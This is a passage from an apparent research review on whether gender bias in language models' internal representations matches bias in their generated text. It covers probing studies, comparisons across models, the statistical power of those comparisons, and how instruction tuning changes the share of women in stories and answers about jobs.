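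Researchers could measure $D$ for two control sets of words with no stereotyped link to jobs, such as months and colours, to help separate debiasing from the other effects of chat training. If that gap also narrowed, chat training probably made the vectors more uniform in general. The chat model's distributions were more concentrated, and clusters of gender words visible in the base model largely disappeared. Both changes are as consistent with this explanation as with debiasing.

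Measuring only the last layer also makes it hard to tell whether tuning removes bias or hides it. If a tuned model keeps its stereotypes in the middle layers and suppresses them just before generating text, its last layer will look less biased, much as it would if tuning had removed them. In the vision-language models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested, the female lean for some occupations appeared in the middle layers and shrank sharply towards the last.

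Nizhnichenkov and colleagues also did not measure bias in the output of either pair of models, so their results cannot show that the narrower gaps made any output fairer. They recommend that future studies test this link.

Jeliński and colleagues did measure both levels. Besides their blended models, they separately trained 21 copies of Llama with different proportions of harmful examples. The absolute correlation between the shift in the vectors and the change on a stereotype benchmark was 0.87. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change vectors and output together. However, both measures changed in a single jump between no harmful data and 10% harmful data, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between training with and without harmful data. The copies trained on harmful data also became more biased, and adding an association may be easier than removing one.

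### Reading gender with a trained probe

Cosines between chosen words can miss gender information stored elsewhere in the vectors. A probe, like the one Orgad and colleagues trained on RoBERTa, searches the vectors more widely. Its compression score measures how much its predictions shorten the encoding of a list of gender labels.

Without any information, each label costs one bit, because there are two options. With a prediction, the cost is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A correct label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave it 0.1. The researchers divide the labels into blocks, pay full price for the first, train the probe on it, and use the probe to predict the second. They then retrain on both blocks to predict the third, and so on:

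$$L=t_1-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{n\in B_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_n\mid h_n),\qquad \text{compression}=\frac{N}{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $S$ the number of blocks, $t_1$ the size of the first block, and $B_{i+1}$ the next block to predict. The probe trained on the first $i$ blocks assigns probability $p_i$ to the correct label $y_n$ from the hidden state $h_n$. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 150 bits in total. Compression is then 1,000/250, or 4. If the vectors held no gender information, compression would be about 1, or slightly less if the probe assigned high probability to wrong labels.

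Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied this method to encoder models in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*. Their probe predicted the gender of people described in a dataset of almost 400,000 biographies. They compared BERT-large models trained on gender-swapped text during pretraining, when a model first learns language, with models trained on such text afterwards.

| BERT-large | Compression, last layer | StereoSet score | Gender neutrality score |
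|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 63.99 | 58.70 |
| Swapped text during pretraining | 11.98 | 70.59 | 84.26 |
| Swapped text afterwards | 20.34 | 69.14 | 84.56 |

The ideal score on both benchmarks is 100. The two debiased models score almost equally well on them, but only the one debiased during pretraining had much lower compression, so a developer who checked only these benchmarks would miss the difference. However, the model debiased later did slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs than the untreated model, so the two debiased models were not equivalent on every test of their predictions.

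These results suggest that the stage of training matters. The debiased BERT that Nizhnichenkov and colleagues used came from a 2020 project on reducing gender bias in pretrained models. If that project swapped genders during pretraining, the BERT half of their study is mostly evidence about building a less biased model rather than tuning a finished one.

Halving the compression also removes less gender information than it seems to. At a compression of 23.08, the gender labels of 1,000 biographies take about 43 bits to encode, and at 11.98 they take about 83. The typical probability the probe gave to the correct gender fell only from about 97% to 94%. Much of this information is harmless in itself, because biographies usually contain names and pronouns that reveal the person's gender.

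### Changing the vectors during task training

In their occupation experiment, Orgad and colleagues changed the training biographies in several ways. The last column of the table shows how strongly the classifier's accuracy gap between women and men in each occupation is linked to the share of women in that occupation, where 0 means no link.

| Version of RoBERTa | Compression | Link to share of women |
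|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 | |
| Pretrained, before task training | 10.12 | |
| Trained on the original biographies | 4.12 | 0.76 |
| Balanced by leaving out biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Task training without any debiasing cut compression from 10.12 to 4.12. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found large reductions when they trained three encoders to identify occupations. A model can therefore lose gender information by learning something else, which is another reason not to attribute the changes in Llama 2 specifically to bias training.

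Less gender information did not reliably mean less biased predictions either. Deleting names and gendered words lowered compression most but barely changed the link to the share of women, while leaving out biographies had the opposite effect. Orgad and colleagues also froze RoBERTa and trained only the classification layer on balanced data. The link was just 0.15, so output bias can be low even when the embeddings have not changed.

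The coreference results are the best evidence for the view that debiasing can change the vectors. The probe predicted the stereotypical gender of occupations it had not seen in training, which comes closer to measuring a stereotype. Compression rose from 0.96 in pretrained RoBERTa to 1.98 after ordinary coreference training. When gender-swapped copies of the training text were added, it rose to 1.50, about half the increase.

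The researchers then retrained only the part of each system that makes the coreference decisions, using the original, biased data. If the swapped text had only taught that part to ignore stereotypes in the vectors, most of the bias should have returned. The WinoBias gap rose from 2.30 to 3.67 points, still well below the 6.07 points of the system never trained on swapped text, so some of the improvement must have been in the vectors. Debiasing during task training can therefore change an encoder's embeddings, but this result does not show that chat training does the same in a decoder.

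Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, give a reason to doubt that tuning changes the embeddings completely. They trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as which of two emotions is more positive, and applied them to pairs of social groups that chat models often refuse to compare. Across thirteen models, including eleven instruction-tuned ones such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probes generally detected a preference for women over men in professions. Tang and colleagues did not compare tuned models with their base versions, so tuning may have reduced these preferences, but the probes could still detect them.

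### Four meanings of "removed"

Whether tuning removes bias depends partly on what "removed" means. The weakest standard is that the gap between male and female associations is smaller. A stricter standard is that the gap is no larger than a random baseline would produce. An even stricter one is that a trained probe cannot recover the gender information from the vectors. The strictest standard for a user is that the model's output is unbiased on every task.

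| Study | Smaller gap | No better than random | Not recoverable by a probe | Absent from output on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nizhnichenkov and colleagues, Llama 2 | In three of four comparisons | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bouchouchi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Yes | No | Not tested | No |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, swapped text in pretraining | Yes, in the last layer | Not at every layer | No | No |
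| Orgad and colleagues, coreference with swapped text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Not tested | Not tested | No | Not tested |

The random baselines in this table differ. Bouchouchi and colleagues compared the gender direction with random directions in the same model, and found that latent polarization fell but stayed above the range for random directions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared each model with one of the same design but random weights, and required a debiased model to do no worse at any layer. This standard can be lenient because an untrained network still passes along traces of its input, including words such as "she". On biographies, RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61, compared with 4.12 for the ordinary occupation classifier, so the classifier would meet the standard in this comparison despite its clearly biased predictions.

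A probe that finds nothing is not conclusive either. The probe found no occupational stereotypes in pretrained RoBERTa (compression on the coreference test was below 1), but a version of WEAT for hidden states found a larger effect in that model (0.49) than in the trained coreference system (0.35). The probe had few occupations to learn from, so it may have missed stereotypes that were present.

A model could meet the standard for output and still fail the probe test if its embeddings encode a stereotype that never affects the text it generates. Researchers cannot test every task, so they can only gather evidence that a model meets the output standard, but a single failure, such as the bedtime stories of the fine-tuned Llama, is enough to show that it does not.

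## Comparing models with one another and items within one model

Bias in embeddings can be compared with bias in generated text across models or across occupations within one model. A developer choosing between two models wants to know whether the one with more biased embeddings also generates more biased text. A researcher studying a single model may want to know whether the occupations most gendered in its embeddings are also the most gendered in its text. The two kinds of bias can correlate in one comparison but not in the other, which explains some of the disagreement between published studies.

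### Two correlations from the same scores

Suppose three models write about a nurse, a librarian, a cook and an electrician. The table lists each model's scores in that order, with positive numbers indicating a female lean. Latent spread is the standard deviation of the latent scores, in arbitrary units.

| Model | Latent scores | Latent spread | Output scores | Output polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
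| A | 1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40 | 1.0 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.12, 0.16, −0.16, −1.12 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.70, 0.10, −0.10, −0.70 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.3, −0.3, −0.9 | 0.6 |

Within each model, the four occupations rank in the same order in the vectors and in the text, so the rank correlation is 1. But model A has the most biased vectors and the least biased text, and model C has the opposite. Across the three models, the rank correlation between latent spread and output polarization is −1, so a developer who chose the model with the smallest latent spread would get the most stereotyped text.

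The reverse can also happen. Suppose latent spread and output polarization rose together across models, but every model's text ordered the occupations as librarian, electrician, nurse, cook. Latent spread would then rank the models perfectly by output polarization, but within each model the rank correlation between the occupations' order in the vectors and in the text would be 0.

A simple equation shows what each kind of agreement requires:

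$$o_{mi}=a_m+k_m\,s_{mi}+e_{mi}$$

Here $s_{mi}$ is the latent score of occupation $i$ in model $m$, $o_{mi}$ is its output score, $a_m$ is the model's general lean towards one gender, and $e_{mi}$ is the error left unexplained by the latent score. The slope $k_m$ is the change in output score for each one-unit rise in latent score. The best-fitting slopes for the models in the table are 0.22, 0.55 and 1.32. Agreement within a model requires a positive slope and small errors. Ranking models by their vectors also requires similar slopes, or at least slopes that do not fall as latent spread rises.

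Tuning can change the slope of the relationship between bias in a model's vectors and bias in its text. In the debiasing experiment by Bouchouchi and colleagues, Llama's text became much more neutral while its latent spread at layer 20 fell only slightly, yet the correlation between the tuned model's vectors and text stayed high for professions. That correlation does not show that vectors can rank different models, and Bouchouchi and colleagues state that they compared vectors and text within single models.

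Pooling occupations from several models into one correlation does not solve the problem. The twelve pairs of scores in the table have a Pearson correlation of 0.78, which looks like good evidence that the levels agree, but latent spread ranks the models in exactly the wrong order.

Jeliński and colleagues pool many pairs of a fine-tuned version and a social group in their correlations. They conclude that their measure detects whether a version has become more biased, but not which groups the change affects. Their evidence therefore mainly concerns differences between versions of a model, and provides little support for agreement between items within one version.

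In the experiment with Chilean surnames, X also compared 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, and found a correlation of 0.065 between the strength of a status association and its effect on decisions (p = 0.565). If the combinations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.16 to 0.28, much narrower than the −0.59 to 0.79 for the eight models alone. The small number of models therefore does not fully explain the weak link between association and decision. This result is only a parallel to the relation between embeddings and generated text, since X did not measure vectors.

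### A comparison of 19 models

The main study comparing models is *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, by Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022). They tested 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. The largest was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters.

They tested the embeddings with CEAT, a version of WEAT for hidden states. It measures whether words for a group lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. They also used ILPS, a likelihood test that measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy" in a blank.

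To measure bias in the models' output, the researchers fine-tuned each model to detect toxic comments and hate speech, then measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless text about each group. They also had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia and used classifiers to rate the toxicity and sentiment of the continuations. They excluded seven models from this second test because their training made them poorly suited to generating text, so its correlations are based on 12 models.

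Each model's bias score on a test was the variance of its scores for different groups. If men and women scored the same, the variance would be zero. CEAT used only "man" and "woman" for gender, and the variance of two numbers depends only on the size of the difference between them. A model that associates unpleasant words more with women therefore gets the same score as one that associates them more with men by the same amount.

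The table shows the correlations for gender across models. The second column comes from a follow-up test in which Cao and colleagues replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 non-toxic words, such as "respect", and 20 toxic ones, such as "stupid".

| Output-level test | CEAT, original words | CEAT, toxicity words | ILPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
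| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

With the original words, CEAT barely predicted which models had more biased output. Switching to the toxicity words raised all three correlations with toxicity tests and lowered the one with sentiment, as the matching view predicts. The high correlation of 0.91 comes from only 12 models, and squaring differences gives one unusually biased model a lot of influence over it. The same change of words left the correlation for race at 0.41, so the improvement did not extend to every kind of bias.

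Cao and colleagues also compared StereoSet, another likelihood test, with how stereotyped the generated text was, and found a correlation of −0.32 for gender. They tried to correct two mismatches between the tests, but only for race, and neither correction produced a useful positive correlation. Restricting both tests to the same four racial groups moved the correlation from −0.18 to 0.08, and using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts moved it to 0.02.

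Settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, can also affect its output score. For five prompts about Islam, raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of continuations with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%. Cao and colleagues kept such settings fixed in their main comparison. A ranking based on output scores from several papers might reflect differences in settings as much as differences between models.

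Most of the study's tests measure whether a model treats men and women as equally pleasant or toxic, so the study provides less evidence about occupational stereotypes than its size suggests. A model could pass these tests and still make every nurse a woman and every electrician a man. The tested models also predate the instruction-tuned chatbots at the center of the debate about hidden bias.

### How many models a comparison needs

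In a study that compares models, each model is one data point, no matter how many sentences the researchers give it. With five models, as in Delobelle and colleagues' comparison of tests, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.71 with eight models, 0.58 with 12, and 0.46 with 19.

Studies of so few models can easily miss a real relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of 12 models would find a significant result only about 37% of the time, and one of 19 models about 59% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take around 30 models.

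These calculations assume that the models are independent, but the 19 models included four sizes of GPT-2 and four of ALBERT. Models from one family share most of their design and training text, so the effective sample is smaller than 19.

The correlation of −0.12 between CEAT and bias in detecting toxic comments has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.35, even if all 19 models are treated as independent. This makes a strong positive correlation unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

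Comparing occupations within one model makes data easier to collect, since adding 50 occupations takes much less work than finding 50 independent models. But adding occupations only makes the estimate of the slope for that model more precise. It does not help establish whether the slope is similar in other models.

### Stereotypes about women in BERT and Llama 2

Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem compared bias in the vectors with bias in the output, separately for BERT, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, then asked in which model the two agreed most closely. Close agreement does not show which model is most biased. In the toy example, agreement was perfect in all three models, although some produced much more stereotyped text than others.

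For the vectors, they used a method called Directional Embedding Probing, which, as its name suggests, tests which way an embedding leans.

| Model | Female-aligned scores | Correlation between levels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% to 60% | 0.39 | 0.054 |
| Llama-2-7B | Intermediate | Inconsistent | |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% to 100% | 0.55 | 0.0008 |

The correlations are point-biserial, meaning that one of the two measures has only two possible values, such as "stereotyped" and "not stereotyped". If the two-valued measure is the output, the formula is

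$$r_{pb}=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The correlation between embedding score and stereotyped output is $\frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average embedding scores of the items with stereotyped and non-stereotyped output, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the embedding scores, and $q$ is the share of items with stereotyped output. If the averages are 0.62 and 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.20 and half the items have stereotyped output, the correlation is 1.1 × 0.5, or 0.55. If 90% of the items had stereotyped output instead, it would be 0.33. Models that produce stereotypes at different rates can therefore have different correlations even when their averages and standard deviations are the same.

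The authors conclude that instruction tuning is associated with clearer agreement between embeddings and text. The chat model did have the highest correlation, but it is important to check whether 0.55 is reliably higher than BERT's 0.39. That depends on the number of items, which the published correlations and p-values make it possible to infer using the standard test for a correlation:

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

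For the chat model, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.0008 if there are about 34 items. For BERT, a correlation of 0.39 has a p-value of 0.054 if there are about 25 items. Both item counts are unpublished and have been inferred.

To calculate confidence intervals, statisticians usually transform a correlation with $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, because $z$ has an approximately normal distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The chat model's $z$ is 0.618 with a standard error of 0.180, and BERT's is 0.412 with a standard error of 0.213. Converted back to correlations, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.26 to 0.75 for the chat model and −0.01 to 0.68 for BERT.

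The intervals overlap almost completely. The difference between the two $z$ values is 0.207, with a standard error of 0.279 if the samples are independent, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.46. One correlation is significant and the other falls just short of significance, but this does not mean the two differ significantly. If the true correlations were exactly 0.55 and 0.39, the researchers would need about 370 items per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

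BERT also had a different output task, so a fairer test of instruction tuning is to compare the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which both continued stories. However, a base model may wander off the subject, which would make its output score noisier. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 in both versions and the reliability of the embedding measure is 0.8. If the reliability of the output measure is 0.9 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, the expected observed correlations are 0.59 for the chat model and 0.40 for the base model. The chat model's embeddings and output would seem to agree more closely only because its stories were easier to score.

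All seven stereotype categories in Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem's study concern women. Without male stereotypes for comparison, a high female-aligned score could mean either that a model associates women with these particular traits or that its vectors lean female in general. Their Llama 2 scores might reflect this general lean. It also appeared in the comparison of job words, where the base model's female words were closer than its male words even to stereotypically male jobs.

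The study is still useful evidence that embeddings and text can agree moderately in an instruction-tuned model, beyond the small set of occupations that Bouchouchi and colleagues used, but it is weak evidence that tuning improves the agreement.

### Putting different models on one scale

Even a study with enough models would need embedding scores that are comparable across them. Hidden states differ across models in length, number of dimensions and arrangement. Jeliński and colleagues warned that cosines are hard to compare even between two versions of one model. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the cosines unchanged, so the difficulty arises when tuning stretches or bends the space.

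After the best possible rotation to make the vectors of two Llama versions comparable, the embedding scores were no better than chance at detecting which versions had become more biased. By contrast, the method based on anchor sentences worked even when the reference was another fine-tuned version instead of the base model, with a correlation in 8 of 9 settings. All these comparisons were between versions of the same base model, so they do not establish that the method could compare Llama with Gemma.

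The choice of layer also complicates comparison. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a passage ended with the correct answer or a stereotyped one. The probes worked best at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layers 21 to 23 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers then estimated how strongly each layer's hidden states influenced the model's choice of answer, and found that the last layer had the strongest influence in all three models.

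The distance between the two peaks was 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. Measuring all three models at layer 20 would compare different stages of processing. Measuring each model at the layer where a probe works best would show where a stereotype is easiest to read, not where it most affects the answer. These results average over six social categories, including gender identity, and four languages, so the layers could differ for gender stereotypes alone.

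Even equal scores at well-chosen layers could affect models' output differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) estimated a direction in the hidden states that represents a person's expertise, using sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. They then had models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job. In the Gemma models, the decisions were related to the candidates' expertise scores, while Llama-3-8B relied on other attributes. A gender gap in these scores would therefore affect hiring decisions more in Gemma than in Llama.

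Fuentes and Mueller also had the models answer work questions from people who described themselves as a man or a woman. They report that gender affected the internal expertise scores but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. However, in a note on their main results, they report no significant differences by gender or race. Their evidence that models differ in how they use expertise is therefore stronger than their evidence of a hidden gender bias.

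*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from systems that recommend books and films. When the researchers removed a gender direction from Qwen3-32B's hidden states, the internal bias score for film recommendations fell from 0.001 to 0.00014, but the output bias score rose from 0.359 to 0.764. Ranking the two versions by internal score would therefore have given the wrong order for output bias. The researchers suggest that the intervention destabilized the recommendations, so the higher output score does not necessarily reflect stronger gender stereotyping.

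### Models with measurements at both levels

Most of the open-weight models that researchers have tested at both levels are small, and few are recent:

| Study | Models | Newest model released | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 19 models, up to GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2021 | Classifications and continuations |
| Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem | BERT, Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 2023 | Filled blanks and stories |
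| Bouchouchi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B | 2024 | Continuations, stories and reading exercises |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B | 2024 | Answers to work questions and hiring decisions |
| Tumurchuluun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | 2025 | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Jeliński and colleagues | Versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma-3-4B | 2025 | Harmful, stereotyped and toxic responses |

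The experiments with first names and biographies add OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues add four vision-language models. The last two studies in the table cover several social categories, so they provide less evidence about gender than their lists of models suggest. All the text models named here have fewer than 10 billion parameters, except Qwen3-32B in the study of recommendations.

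No study appears to have measured gender bias in both the embeddings and the generated text of an open-weight model released in 2026. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, but it tests only their output. Most showed some gender bias when attributing stereotyped phrases to a gender, making moral judgements, or both. The models differed markedly in which gender they favoured and how strongly. The results for Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 may therefore not hold for newer models.

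OLMo 3 would be a good model for extending the evidence. Gadhia and colleagues measured the output of its 7B base model and of the versions after each of three tuning stages, but not their vectors. These four versions share a design and a starting point, so researchers could compare them more safely than unrelated models. Four versions are too few for a useful correlation, but measuring the same occupations in both the vectors and the text would show whether the two change at the same stage of training.

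## Whether tuned models write less stereotyped text

Tuning can hide gender bias only if it makes the generated text less biased, for example if a chatbot makes nurses women less often than its base model did. Fine-tuning designed to reduce bias made short continuations from Llama, Mistral and Gemma more neutral. But ordinary instruction tuning has other aims, and studies disagree on whether it raises or lowers bias.

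### Opposite results from the same two models

Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, including models released after the paper first appeared. Their benchmark, OccuGender, covers 20 US jobs held mostly by women (on average, 89%) and 20 held mostly by men (94%). Half of its 50 prompts ask about gender directly, as in "Picture a nurse. What is the nurse's gender?" The other half ask indirectly, for example about the last time the model met a nurse. They supply the opening "I met a nurse the other day", and the model then continues with "he", "she" or "they".

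The researchers separately added up the probabilities of male words, female words, and a third group they call "diverse", which includes non-binary answers and words that leave the gender open. They rescaled the three totals to sum to 100%. The table shows these percentages for the indirect prompts, with the base model before the arrow and the tuned version after.

| Model | Female answers, women's jobs | Male answers, men's jobs | Diverse answers, women's jobs |
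|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 59.2 → 60.6 | 89.6 → 81.4 | 3.9 → 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.3 → 86.2 | 87.0 → 80.8 | 3.9 → 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 → 81.1 | 87.2 → 88.7 | 5.6 → 6.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.4 → 87.2 | 86.5 → 94.0 | 8.4 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.0 → 75.0 | 94.0 → 73.0 | 3.6 → 15.8 |

All five tuned models gave more female answers for the women's jobs, while the men's jobs showed no common trend. On the outright questions, however, Gemma 2's female answers for women's jobs fell from 86.9% to 80.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuned models tend to give more diverse answers. Their table shows this clearly for Gemma 2, but the share of diverse answers hardly changed for three of the five models.

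Whether this is an increase in bias depends on the baseline. The base models gave female answers 55% to 66% of the time, well below the real share of women in these jobs, and tuning brought most of the models closer to that share. Compared with an even split, the same change is a clear increase in bias.

The rescaling may also exaggerate the increase, because it discards every answer outside the three groups. Suppose a tuned model assigns 95% probability to the start of a refusal, 4% to female words and 0.5% to each of the other two groups. OccuGender would record 80% female answers, even though the model would rarely give a female answer.

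*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found that instruction tuning made models more stereotyped on a test that is not about jobs. Its dataset, GEST, has 3,565 statements, such as "I am emotional", that illustrate 16 stereotypes. The researchers put each statement in quotation marks and compared the probabilities the model gave to "he" and "she" as the speaker. If "he" is three times as likely as "she" for the stereotypically male statements and 1.5 times as likely for the female ones, the stereotype rate is 3/1.5, or 2, where 1 is neutral.

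This ratio excludes "they", so a tuned model that moved most of its probability to "they" could still get a higher stereotype rate. Pikuliak and colleagues also caution that they read probabilities from the models and did not use the models as chatbots.

By contrast, *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) found less gender bias in two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alpaca, than in base models, by what the researchers call a wide margin. They asked five Llama-based models what work a friend who had just lost a job should look for, varying the friend's pronoun and country of origin. They then sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories and measured how far the results were from an equal distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same mix of pronouns in every category, whereas its base model associated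 some pronouns with stereotyped jobs.

Part of that margin may be noise. For the English prompts, the base Llama 3 suggested only 7,837 jobs, while the tuned version suggested 281,124. The base model's jobs, spread evenly over 22 categories and four pronouns, would come to about 89 per combination, and chance alone would typically move that number by around 11%. For the tuned model, chance would typically move the number by about 2%. A model that suggests few jobs therefore looks less equal even if it has no bias, although noise of this size would not by itself produce the stereotyped pattern the researchers describe.

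OccuGender and the job-advice study both include Llama-3-8B and its tuned version, so a difference between models cannot explain their disagreement. But OccuGender measures which gender the model assigns to a person with a given job, while the job-advice study measures which jobs it recommends to a person of a given gender. If a model answered both from one consistent set of probabilities and recommended the same jobs to women and men, it would also give every job the same mix of genders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct evidently does not work this way. It can treat a friend called "he" and a friend called "she" alike when giving advice, and still usually refer to a nurse as "she".

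In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the same pair of models on places instead of jobs and found a mixed result. They asked whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places. Tuning shifted some places towards women, but the main pairings, such as women with kitchens and men with garages, stayed largely the same.

### More women, in the same order

Most characters in stories by recent chatbots are women, which older research on gender bias would not predict. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten tuned models, four of them open, for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. They collected 75 stories per occupation from each model and inferred the main character's gender from the first name. This method was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories they checked.

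Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. Across the ten models, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Yet when the occupations were ranked by their share of male characters, the order was still stereotyped. The researchers compared each model's ranking with people's ratings of how male each job seems, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of jobs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the four open models, from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families, tau was between 0.69 and 0.74. A tau of 0.70 means that about 85% of pairs are in the same order. All ten models' rankings matched these ratings more closely than they matched the actual share of men in each job.

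Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found a similar lean towards women when they asked Llama-3.1-70B and two GPT models for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations. Women were the majority even in most jobs that men dominate in reality. The exceptions were manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, where the share of women had hardly changed from older models. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem also found that the vectors of Llama 2's chat version leaned female.

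A simple equation shows how the share of women can rise while the order of jobs stays the same:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=a+b\,s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of women in texts about job $i$, and $s_i$ is how strongly the model associates that job with women. The slope $b$ is how much this association affects the text, and $a$ is a general preference for female characters. If tuning raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, it multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by the same factor for every job.

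Suppose a base model writes 90% of nurses, 60% of librarians, 40% of cooks and 10% of electricians as women, and tuning multiplies the odds of a woman by nine for every job. The shares become 99%, 93%, 86% and 50%. The average rises from 50% to 82%, but the jobs stay in the same order. A job that starts at 1%, as plumber might, rises only to 8%, which could be why manual jobs seem unaffected.

Whether the tuned model in this example is less biased depends on the measure. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, use three measures based on the shares of texts about men and women. "Skew" is the average of the men's share minus the women's share. "Neutrality" averages the size of that difference and ignores its sign, so a higher score is less neutral, despite the name. "Stereotype" is the share of texts that match a job's usual gender minus the share that contradict it.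 The polarization score of Bouchouchi and colleagues instead measures how far the jobs lie from their own average:

$$\mathrm{polarization}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\mathrm{bias}(i)-\mu|}{1+|\mu|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of jobs and $\mu$ is their average bias score. For the four jobs in the example, the measures change as follows:

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
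| Skew | 0 | −0.64 |
| Neutrality | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Stereotype | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Polarization | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Kendall's tau between the two orders | | 1 |

Studies could use these numbers to report either that tuning increased bias or that it cut bias by more than half. The fall in polarization is the most misleading result. The model's association between jobs and gender affects the odds as much as before, but the score falls because the percentage of women is now close to 100 for three of the four jobs, which leaves little room for them to differ.

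It is less certain that tuning causes the surplus of women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* attributes it to alignment, after finding that 82% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL were men. But GPT-2 XL is a much older and smaller model with different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. OccuGender compares tuned and untuned versions of the same models. On its indirect prompts, tuning raised the share of female answers for men's jobs in only two of the five pairs. The surplus of women may therefore be limited to stories and biographies, or to newer models.

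### The words used for women and men

Text with equal numbers of women and men can still be stereotyped if the model describes them differently. To test for this, Mickel and colleagues generated biographies without specifying a gender and found the words that distinguished those about women from those about men in the same occupation. They then did the same for biographies generated with the gender specified. To compare a word list from the first set with one from the second, they measured the cosine distance from each word in the first list to its nearest word in the second, then averaged the distances.

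In all three models, when the gender in a biography was unspecified, the words used for each gender were closer to those used when that same gender was specified. The difference between the genders grew on average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini wrote about more women in male-dominated jobs. This measure detects any difference in wording, not just a stereotyped one. The researchers removed pronouns from the lists, but a word such as "mother" would still bring the two lists for women closer together.

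Su and colleagues had GPT-4 write equal numbers of stories about a man or a woman in each place, so a count of characters would have found no bias. In the stories set on a terrace, the men had whiskey and cigars, while the women expressed their feelings and connected with nature. Men acted, rather than being acted on, in more than 80% of cases, compared with around half for women.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

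If small changes to a prompt can change a bias score, a single prompt is a poor basis for deciding whether tuning lowered bias. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models on descriptions of people with features such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

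$$\mathrm{APD}=\tfrac12\sum_{g}\left|P_1(g)-P_2(g)\right|$$

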